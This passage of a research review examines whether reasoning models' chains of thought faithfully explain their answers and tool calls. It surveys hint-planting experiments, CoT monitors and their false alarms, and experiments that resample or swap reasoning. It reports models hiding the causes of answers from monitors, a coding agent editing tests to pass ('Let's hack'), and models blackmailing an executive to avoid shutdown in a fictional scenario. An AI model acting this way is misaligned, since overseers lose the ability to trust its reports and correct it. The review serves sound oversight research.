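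These percentages don't depend on what the models wrote. When Llama-3.2-3B failed to use the calculator, it may have stated a plan to use it, stated a plan to work without it, or written nothing about tools. Only the first would be an omission, so the 54.0% can't be compared with the 5% omission rate in the invented run. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares a model's moves in games with beliefs read from its internal activations or reported by the model when asked, so it doesn't measure stated plans either.

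### Judges and hidden reasoning

Anyone who wants to count omissions in thousands of turns will probably use a model as the judge, as Yang and colleagues did. They checked their judge against a second one, DeepSeek-V3, on 50 comparisons. The two gave the same score in 46% of cases and came within one point of each other in 94%. When Gemini scored the same material twice at its default temperature, it repeated its score only 54% of the time. This may be good enough for the scores' intended use, ranking models by similarity. But the checks didn't cover the five labels, so they don't show how reliably the judge recognises an omission.

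Deb and Krishnan also tried a second grader on 100 weekly rationales. It listed exactly the same problems as the first grader only 43% of the time, but the two agreed 89% of the time on which of the real problems the model had named. They disagreed mostly about calm weeks, which don't affect the results. Whether a grader is accurate enough therefore depends on what the researchers count. The software around the grader can also fail. In an earlier draft, Deb and Krishnan had results from only 20 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 50 scenarios because their grading program had silently read out-of-date files for the rest.

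The measured omission rate is especially sensitive to a judge's mistakes when omissions are rare. Suppose a judge reads the 400 stated plans in the invented run and finds all 20 omissions, but also wrongly labels 5% of the other 380 plans as omissions. It would report 39 omissions, nearly half of them false, for a rate of almost 10% instead of 5%.

Researchers could avoid some of these mistakes by having a program check whether a call to `get_weather` occurred, so that the judge only needs to extract the plan from the text. The judge should preferably do this before seeing the calls, because after seeing a call for "Boston, MA" it might read that argument into a vague plan to check the weather. Somebody would still have to decide whether a plan for "Boston" and a call for "Boston, MA" are a parameter mismatch. Yang and colleagues' definition, which covers any argument whose value differs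 from the plan, could support either answer.

A bigger problem is that it's unclear what kind of text the judge read. Yang and colleagues' instructions describe part of it as the model's internal reasoning, but their paper doesn't specify whether this was raw or summarized. It could have been raw for an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, but only a summary for GPT-5 and Gemini. Some of the text may also have come from ReAct, a framework the researchers used that usually has a model write a short thought in its visible output before each action. A difference in omission rates between two companies' models might therefore partly reflect the kind of text available for each.

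A summary can also change a turn's label. In the umbrella example, the model dropped its plan to call `get_weather`, so a careful judge who read the raw reasoning would label the turn consistent. The summary kept the plan, so a judge who read the summary would label it an omission.

A few such summaries could distort the count. If the summariser turned a rejected idea into a plan in 10 of the 595 uneventful turns, and the model made no call in any of them, a researcher would count 30 omissions among 410 plans, a rate of 7.3%. If it instead dropped the plan from 10 of the 20 real omissions, the researcher would count 10 omissions among 390 plans, or 2.6%. The judge would label the 10 lost omissions consistent, because those turns would appear to contain neither a plan nor a call.

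Researchers could measure this distortion directly with an open-weight model by scoring the same turns twice, once from the raw reasoning and once from a summary of it, and counting how many labels changed. The result would apply only to the summariser they used, but it would give some idea of how far to trust an omission rate based only on summaries.

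## Experiments on what thoughts omit and what observers can predict from them

Counting how often a model carries out its stated plans doesn't show whether its thoughts mention what led to the action. Suppose a model's thoughts contain "I'll call `search_web` because it has the latest forecast", and the model then calls `search_web`. The call matches the plan, but the developer's instructions might recommend `search_web` for everything, and the model might have called it only for that reason.

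Researchers can detect omissions like this by planting a cause and checking whether the thoughts mention it. The results give fairly poor support for reading thoughts as explanations. Other researchers test whether an observer can predict or detect what the model does from its reasoning, and their results are much better.

### Planting a hint

The usual experiment uses multiple-choice questions. Researchers ask a model a question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]". They keep the cases where the answer moves to the hinted option and calculate

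$$F = \frac{\text{cases where the thoughts mention the hint}}{\text{cases where the answer moved to the hint}}.$$

In 2025, Anthropic published results for two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, averaged over all types of hint. One of the more worrying hints told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. Claude mentioned this hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

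The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Anthropic describes a question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint pointing to the wrong answer, fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. A developer debugging this answer would probably look for a gap in the model's medical knowledge, even though the cause was a line in the prompt.

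*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the researchers' forum summary, adds that both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Claude's rate was 44% lower in relative terms on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU, an easier set covering many subjects. R1's was 32% lower. Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

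A model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an answer as caused by the hint only if the model gives it with the hint and would not have given it without the hint. Nobody can observe both for the same run, so researchers have to estimate the share of answers that the hint caused from many runs.

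Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 30 of 100 runs with the hint and 6 of 100 without it. The hint then accounts for about 24 of the 30 hinted answers, so thoughts that mention the hint whenever it caused the answer might do so in only 80% of those 30 runs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the measured rate by the minimum share of cases that the hint caused, and capping the result at 1. If a monitor finds signs of the hint's influence in the thoughts from 12 of the 30 runs, the measured rate is 40%, and dividing by 80% gives a corrected rate of 50%.

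### Open-weight models in 2026

Anthropic tested models from only two companies. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

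Young's models also chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to in about 30% of the hinted runs, so the test still had many cases to examine. Mayne and colleagues, whose own experiments appear below, expect hint tests to become useless as models improve and stop falling for hints.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) looked separately at the thoughts and final answers in 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint.

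| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts mention the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thoughts don't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore miss the hint in about two thirds of the cases, compared with 11.8% for someone who also read the raw reasoning. This is a strong argument for reading the reasoning, although 11.8% is still a lot if the omitted cause is the one that matters.

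*Lie to Me* interprets a similar gap as a sign that models "systematically suppress" what they know. The table is weak evidence for that. The thoughts mention the hint in 87.8% of cases, and the answers mention it in 32.8%. If the two were independent, 59% of cases would mention the hint only in the thoughts, slightly more than the 55.4% that Young found. Thoughts usually run to thousands of tokens, while the answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, so a model with no tendency to conceal anything could produce much the same gap.

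The gap between thoughts and answers varies greatly between models. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers mentioned the hint, although 93% of its thoughts did. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its thoughts but not its answer in just 19.6% of cases. The gap also depends on the hint. When a professor endorsed the wrong option, models acknowledged this in both their thoughts and their answers 58.8% of the time. When the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, they mentioned it only in their thoughts 72.2% of the time.

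Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, so all of these figures are approximate. The keywords for a leaked grading program include "evaluation" and "scoring", and those for a hint in the question's metadata include "source". A model could easily use the word "source" on a chemistry question without referring to the hint. The search could also miss a real mention, for example if a model called the professor "the person who asked".

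### How the classifier changes the rate

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me*.

| Classifier | How it works | Share classed as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Searches for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Patterns and a panel | Adds a vote by three models on texts with no match | 82.6% |
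| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The differences are much larger for some hints. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the panel method classed 97.3% of the reasoning as faithful and Sonnet classed 53.9%. They agreed in 56.5% of these cases, barely more than the 53.7% expected by chance at those rates. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, the panel method classed the reasoning as faithful and Sonnet did not.

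The classifiers probably give different results because they look for different things. Suppose the thoughts contain "The professor suggests C, but let me work through it", followed by a bad argument for C. The pattern search accepts this text because it mentions the hint, but Sonnet might reject it because it presents the argument as the reason for the answer.

Each reading suits a different purpose. Even a bare mention of the professor would help a developer find out why the model answered C, because it points to the line in the prompt that needs checking. But someone who claims that the thoughts explain the answer needs the stricter test.

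The choice of classifier can also reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet. DeepSeek R1's rate was 94.8% under the panel method and 74.8% under Sonnet, compared with Anthropic's 39%. Anthropic used different prompts, a different version of R1 and a different classifier, so the increase doesn't show that anything about R1 improved. (Young's paper also describes the 39% as a result for sycophantic hints, but Anthropic gives it as the average for all types.)

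Hint experiments therefore show that models often leave out a cause of their answers. They don't reliably measure how often this happens, and a rate found in one study doesn't carry over to another.

### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

A monitor is a person or model that reads another model's reasoning or actions to flag certain behaviour. To test whether the reasoning helps, researchers can give one monitor only the actions and another both the actions and the reasoning, then compare how much each catches. Without the actions-only monitor, a high detection rate might only show that the behaviour was obvious from the actions.

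Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a program but instead edits the tests so that the faulty program passes. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions might detect the edit, but it can't easily tell cheating from a legitimate correction to a bad test. Cheating is much easier to identify if the monitor can read the agent's reasoning and that reasoning contains a plan to get around the tests.

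Baker and colleagues (2025), mostly at OpenAI, studied this kind of misbehaviour in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, cite it to support the claim that monitors could catch more by reading the reasoning than by watching actions alone. Misbehaving models often write plain statements such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Baker is one of the roughly 40 people who signed Korbak and colleagues' paper, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of monitoring reasoning.

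Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a set of public tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Some of them change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect the effect from the model's text. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the score, called g-mean², as

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 20% of the innocent ones scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

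These tests need many runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies them to a new model called Beam, and describes sampling 30 responses with each change to the prompt and 30 without it. Some responses are used to select the problems where the change has an effect, and others to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour problems where the effect looked large by chance. The report compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because that model exposes its full chain of thought. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on a model that returns only summaries.

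A monitor can fail even when the reasoning mentions what caused the model's answer. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted misleading cues in questions for six open-weight models and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite monitor the models. In one example, the model openly used an answer it had found in the question's metadata, and the monitor accepted this as a reasonable use of the information. In another, the monitor flagged the model even though it had given a plausible justification for the planted answer.

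False alarms were the bigger problem. The researchers report an "over-sensitivity" of 54.7% for the monitor when it read Qwen3-14B's output. They define this as

$$\text{OSM} = \text{MFR} \times \text{AKR},$$

where MFR is the share of all outputs that the monitor flags and AKR is the share in which the model keeps its original answer. They interpret the product as the share of cases where the monitor raises an alarm although the model resisted the cue, but that holds only if flagging has nothing to do with whether the answer changed. Imagine a perfect monitor that flags exactly the 20% of cases in which the model changed its answer. It raises no false alarms, yet the formula gives $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$.

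The 54.7% is therefore probably too high. But the monitor must have flagged at least 54.7% of the outputs to produce that figure, and the models moved to the planted answer in only about 20% to 27% of cases, so it must have raised many false alarms, however they are counted. A developer who asks a model to scan thousands of logs for suspicious reasoning should expect to read many that contain none.

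### Predicting answers from explanations

Monitors look for a particular behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked more generally whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question.

In one experiment, 18 models answered questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explained their answers. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what each model would answer for a similar patient from the same dataset, who differed in one or two features such as age or cholesterol. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If age had determined the first answer and the explanation mentioned this, the predictor should guess better with the explanation.

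The researchers measured the benefit as

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, and the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.33.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, across 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The conclusion held when the researchers used the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users, which makes it more relevant to thoughts.

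In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although that principle would have predicted the opposite.

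A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it reflected nothing about the model's own decision. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The replacements helped almost as much. The GPT-5 family had the largest difference of the five families, with a gain of 35.9% from the models' own explanations and 31.7% from the replacements. For Gemma 3, the gains were 35.0% and 33.2%.

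The researchers emphasise that models' own explanations were consistently better and attribute this to privileged self-knowledge. But the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another competent model could have supplied after seeing the question and the answer. Developers should be careful about assuming that a helpful explanation describes what happened inside the model.

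Randomness also limits these experiments. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' self-explanations, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect for two models. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall, but less than half.

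### When text omits a cause but still predicts

The results of hint experiments and prediction experiments can both be right, because an observer can still predict an action from text that omits its cause, as with the thoughts in the `search_web` example.

The prediction may fail if the developer removes the instruction. The model may then start calling `get_weather`, and nothing in its earlier thoughts would have indicated this. An omitted cause often doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the model's next action. It matters more in debugging, because the developer wants to know what will happen after a change, and the omitted cause may be what needs changing.

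*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* tests how closely faithfulness and monitorability go together. A monitor failed in its first case study, where DeepSeek-14B, a small open-weight reasoning model, analysed code for security vulnerabilities. Probes and changes to the model's activations gave some evidence that the model internally represented the reasoning in its text and that these representations affected its answers.

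They then asked three OpenAI models to judge whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The judges' majority vote was right on 42% of 59 test cases, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, the judges accepted the model's claim that null characters in a string would cause a buffer overflow, although the mechanism it described was impossible. Two human experts given the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was not impossible.

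The other case study used questions on which a professor's supposed opinion had moved the model from the right answer to a wrong one. The monitor, GPT-5.4, correctly separated 11 of these cases from 11 in which the model had kept the right answer. But it also had access to the correct answer, and a simple rule that checked only the model's final answer scored 22 out of 22 as well. Seven attempts to find a specific place inside the model where the professor's opinion took effect all failed.

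The case studies do not fit the paper's argument neatly. The internal evidence in the security study is only suggestive, since the main effect on the model's verdicts just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.051$). The judges in that study also had to assess whether an analysis was technically sound, which is a different task from predicting what a model will do. A developer could correctly predict that an agent will act on a mistaken analysis without spotting the mistake.

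The second study's perfect score no longer looks like a success for reading thoughts once we compare it with a rule that doesn't read them. The same problem arises with tool calls. If a user asks about the weather in Boston and the only function is `get_weather`, anyone can predict the call from the request, so thoughts that announce the call may match it every time without adding information.

### Unfaithful but informative reasoning

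METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that people had drawn the wrong conclusion from hint experiments. METR sees the chain of thought more as a tool the model uses to work things out than as an account of how it reached its answer. If a task is too hard to do without a chain of thought, the text should contain signs of the work.

Anthropic's hints required almost no work. A model can take in "the answer is [A]" while computing a single token, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required a calculation or a small puzzle to decipher. It attached them to maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

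METR then estimated how well each model could solve each clue without writing any reasoning. In 21,272 runs, the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. METR found only three of these runs where the written reasoning plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

METR uses a looser standard here than Anthropic does, counting the text as faithful if it either acknowledges the clue or contains every major step of the reasoning. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a model might claim it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. The text passes because it includes the calculation, even though the model invented the dream. Under the stricter standard of whether the text mentions the clue, METR found that models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

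The text about the dream would help a developer find an error in the arithmetic, but it would mislead one who wanted to know where the numbers came from. The oddness of the story might at least make that developer suspicious.

METR also built a detector, which used OpenAI's o3 to read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly passed 96.2% of those that hadn't. It still caught 99% when the clues were so simple that the models didn't need to reason about them in writing. Even if a model doesn't mention the clue, an observer can notice that the right answer has appeared without a derivation.

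The detector may have recognised failed attempts at hard problems as much as the use of clues, because the runs with a clue used problems that the models couldn't solve, while the runs without one used problems that they could sometimes solve. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and it acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

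As with a judge counting rare omissions, even a detector with a small error rate can raise mostly false alarms when few runs use a clue. If 10 of 10,000 runs used one, a detector with METR's error rates would flag all 10, along with about 380 that didn't. That may be acceptable if each flagged run is easy to check.

Anthropic's researchers had already limited their conclusion in a similar way. They wrote that monitoring was unlikely to reliably catch rare, catastrophic behaviour in settings like theirs, where the task didn't require written reasoning, but that it might still help people notice problems during training and testing. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* went further, arguing that the result shouldn't much reduce hopes for reading the chain of thought, because the unspoken reasoning was so minimal.

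Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's reasoning might be readable. The model may need to write out its reasoning to do the task, or it may merely tend to. They have more confidence in the first reason, since a tendency could disappear with different training. But models need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks as they can do more computation internally, and OpenAI has reported this change in GPT-6 Astra.

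Hidden influences can also accumulate in long reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint can slightly influence many of a model's small choices, such as which line of argument to pursue, so that each step looks sensible and a search for logical errors finds nothing. The post concludes that this does little damage to monitoring, because a model can't use such nudges to carry out a complicated scheme without writing about it. That may well be right about schemes, but a developer investigating an ordinary mistake has more reason to worry, because the cause could be a slight push towards the wrong tool.

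Some critics object to treating the text as an explanation at all. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning also present it as a way to interpret the model. A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. Failing to mention the professor is different from falsely denying the professor's influence, and text that omits one factor can be accurate about the others.

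Text can also contain mistakes in the steps it includes. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained small models on artificial maths problems for which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation. More than half of those derivations passed the checks on format and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The researchers caution that an invalid derivation doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

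Their standard for validity is strict. In one of their examples, two quantities both equal 21, and a step that used one in place of the other would count as invalid even though it gave the same result. The researchers also trained models on derivations belonging to unrelated problems. These models still answered 82% of problems correctly within the range of difficulty they had trained on, but never generated a valid derivation. Their correct answers were mostly on short problems, which fits METR's view that text is a poor guide when the model doesn't need it.

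These were tiny models trained for one purpose, and commercial models probably don't generate derivations for unrelated problems. The experiment shows only that a model can give right answers after text that doesn't justify them. A developer can't infer from a good result in a log that the reasoning was sound.

### From answers to tool calls

METR's distinction suggests that thoughts are most likely to help explain a tool call when the model needs written reasoning to make it. A model needs no written reasoning to call `get_weather` for Boston, so its thoughts may omit whatever prompted the call. But if it has to compare twelve orders with a returns policy and refund the right ones, it probably has to work through the orders in writing, and the raw reasoning should show how it chose which to refund. That reasoning would be less useful for explaining why the model issued refunds at all when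 the user had only asked whether they were possible.

This is an inference from quiz answers and maths problems. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* notes that agents involve a further link, from reasoning to action, and leaves the effect of companies' thought summaries to future work.

The hint experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could add a line to the developer's instructions that recommends one of two suitable tools, keep the runs in which the model switches to that tool, and count how often the thoughts mention the line. With an open-weight model, they could do this for both the raw reasoning and a summary. In an invented example, if the raw reasoning mentioned the line in 75% of the runs and the summariser kept 60% of those mentions, a developer reading summaries would see the cause in only 45% of the runs. A rate measured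 on raw reasoning is therefore likely to be too optimistic for a summary, because a summariser can easily drop a passing reference to an instruction, especially a private one.

Mayne and colleagues' measure would also work for tool calls. A predictor would guess the model's next call from only the conversation and the available tools, then guess again with the summary, and once more with the raw reasoning. Suppose it is right on 900 of 1,000 turns without any thoughts, 940 with the summary and 970 with the raw reasoning. The summary then removes 40% of the errors, and the raw reasoning removes 70%.

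An average like this could still hide the failures that developers care about most. If the summary mentions an upcoming call in 20 turns but no call follows, a predictor who trusts it will be wrong in all 20, even if summaries improve the predictor's overall accuracy. Researchers should report those turns separately, as Mayne and colleagues did with the explanations that misled every predictor.

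## Experiments that rerun or replace the reasoning

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning influenced its action or only described it beforehand. They either keep the reasoning fixed and resample the action, or replace the reasoning and check whether the action changes.

### One hundred actions from one thought

Let $x$ be everything the model receives before it starts to reason, $r$ one particular piece of raw reasoning, and $a$ the action that follows. A researcher stops the model at the end of $r$, lets it generate an action, returns to the same point and repeats this many times. The share of each action estimates $P(a \mid x, r)$. Rerunning from $x$ alone, with new reasoning each time, estimates

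$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r),$$

which is an average over all the reasoning the model might have generated.

In an invented example, the reasoning ends with a plan to call tool A.

| | Calls tool A | Calls tool B | No call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reruns from this reasoning | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 reruns of the whole request | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The reasoning more than doubled the calls to tool A and cut the missing calls from 40 to 10. But it didn't determine the action, since 30 of the 100 reruns departed from the plan, which was word for word the same in all of them.

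If a model is rerun 100 times from the same thoughts, 90 runs might end in a tool call and ten without one. A developer's log contains only one such run. If it is one of the ten, the developer will probably search the thoughts for what went wrong, although the runs diverged only afterwards, when the software picked tokens at random. If 95 of the 100 runs had ended without a call, it would make much more sense to look for a cause in the thoughts or the prompt. The developer can't distinguish these cases from one trace. Even 100 reruns leave some doubt, because ten missing calls are compatible with a true rate of missing calls from about 6% to 17%.

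The result also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so nearly all the reruns would end in the same action instead of splitting 70–20–10.

### Tool calls that the reasoning leaves open

Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, ran this kind of test on Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a family of open-weight models that read images as well as text. The models could use a Python interpreter, a web search and a tool for zooming in on an image. The researchers sampled 16 continuations of the reasoning that came before the first tool call in a failed attempt. A judge model then grouped the new calls by purpose.

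The 16 calls fell into 2.9 to 3.4 groups on average, depending on the tool. For about 30% of the reasoning texts, all 16 calls fell into one group. So the reasoning usually did not determine even the purpose of the call, at least in failed attempts, where the model may more often have been unsure what to do.

The number of groups doesn't show how widely the calls varied. Sixteen calls in three groups might be split 14–1–1 or 6–5–5. Two calls picked at random would share a purpose 76% of the time in the first case and 29% in the second.

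Kang and colleagues used the variation to train the models. When every attempt at a question that used a tool had failed, they kept the reasoning from a failed attempt and sampled new calls. This produced at least one correct attempt in about 12% of such cases. The fixed text included the marker that opens a tool call, so every continuation contained a call. Counting how often a model omits the call requires ending the fixed text before that marker.

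The paper contains one example of a model failing to make a tool call that it said it would try. The model had to find the number to the left of 1000 in a photo of a Hong Kong street. The answer was 2563, from a telephone number on a theatre's sign. A version trained with a standard method considered bus routes and licence plates, then wrote "Let me try image_zoom_in" in its reasoning, but it carried on reasoning without calling the tool and answered 999. All four of its attempts followed this pattern, while the version trained on resampled calls zoomed in and found the number.

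The quotation comes from raw reasoning, so a summariser can't have invented the plan. Four failures out of four also suggest the cause was more than an unlucky token. But Kang and colleagues chose the example to demonstrate their method, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

### When a choice settles

Stopping the model at several points in its reasoning can show when it starts to favour the action it eventually takes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, which had to navigate a small text maze, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model reasoned before choosing each move, which could be left, right, up or down.

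The researchers examined 1,276 decisions. They added text at up to 80 points in each one to force an immediate answer, then read the probability of each move directly instead of sampling repeatedly. The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 of a blind guess. It averaged 0.92 over the final quarter.

The researchers defined commitment as the point after which the most probable move never changed again. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the most probable move had changed six times on average before then. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence that settled on the move. In all but one of these decisions, the forced choice had stabilised before that sentence, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

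When a model writes "I'll go right", it might therefore have chosen the same move if stopped earlier. The rest of the reasoning can still matter, because commitment can only be identified in hindsight. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that a different move would later become the most likely. The test also required the model to choose a move, so it can't show when a model decides whether to call a tool at all.

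### Swapping reasoning between situations

Okcu and colleagues also gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the forced choice mostly followed the transplanted reasoning. The move that this reasoning had originally ended in had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they transplanted, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move originally chosen for the prompt. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced choice in only 5.8% of cases.

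The results from the shortest transplants are puzzling because these contained only about the first tenth of the reasoning, and at that point in ordinary runs the eventual move had a probability of just 0.35. Perhaps the model tended to favour moving right even before it reasoned, and many of the transplants came from decisions that ended in that move. The longer transplants are better evidence that the reasoning itself redirected the choice.

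A forced choice between four directions is also quite different from a tool call. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) used an agent that issued commands to a simulated file system. It had to archive unlocked log files and never touch locked ones. The researchers created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning between the two. The table shows how many of the 114 pairs led Qwen3-8B to issue a command to move that file.

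| | Reasoning written for the locked file | Reasoning written for the unlocked file |
|---|---|---|
| History says the file is locked | 0 | 43 |
| History says the file is unlocked | At most 2 | 45 |

With reasoning from the wrong history, the model broke the rule in 43 pairs, even though its prompt showed that the file was locked.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses two terms from causal analysis that apply here. The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when researchers change the input but keep the reasoning fixed. The natural indirect effect is the change when they keep the input fixed but use the reasoning the other input would have produced. With the top-left cell of the table as the baseline, the direct effect is at most 2 extra moves and the indirect effect is 43, so almost all of the history's influence on this command passed through the reasoning.

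The content of the reasoning mattered too. On a separate set of saved prompts, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it had no reasoning, and in 6% when it had its own. When the reasoning was replaced with an equal number of dots, the rate was 47%. But when the researchers edited only the reasoning's statements about the lock, the command changed in just one pair. The model seems to have followed the reasoning's conclusion about what to do, even when the stated facts no longer supported it.

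Results were less consistent for Qwen3.5-9B. When the file's lock had never changed, the model behaved much like Qwen3-8B. When the lock had changed once since the start, so that the model had to work out the current state, swapping the reasoning made little difference, partly because Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file.

Reasoning can strongly influence an action without fully determining it, so these swaps need not conflict with the varied calls that Kang and colleagues found after identical reasoning. In the invented example, the reasoning raised the share of calls to tool A from 30% to 70%, but in the other 30% of runs the model still did something else. Mouseli and Moayedi always took the most probable token in the swaps, which would hide this kind of variation. Their commands also left little to fill in, whereas a plan to search the web can lead to many different queries.

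### Removing or inserting a sentence

Replacing all of the reasoning doesn't show which part of it mattered. Deleting a single sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may generate the same idea again a few lines later.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. In their fictional scenario, an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four open-weight models sometimes responded by blackmailing him. For each model, the researchers took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and drew 100 continuations at every sentence.

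Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", usually disappeared after one to four interventions. Removing them barely changed what the models did. Sentences that planned an action, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had a larger effect. So the stated motive seems to have mattered much less than the plan, although a tendency towards self-preservation could still have influenced the models without appearing in the text.

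A plan at the end of the reasoning may have little effect of its own. In another of the paper's experiments, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already led to that answer. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports a similar result for models choosing moves in a game. Removing the concluding paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns, while removing other parts affected the choice.

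The sentence "I'll call get_weather for Boston" would be an excellent predictor of the call, so a summariser would have good reason to keep it, but deleting it from the reasoning might well not change the call. If so, a developer trying to explain the call would learn more from what came before the sentence.

The effect of editing the reasoning also depends on where the inserted text comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives to blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other reasoning had little effect on the blackmail rate. The rate fell much more, in some cases to zero, when the model generated the sentences at the insertion point and the researchers selected those with the intended meaning.

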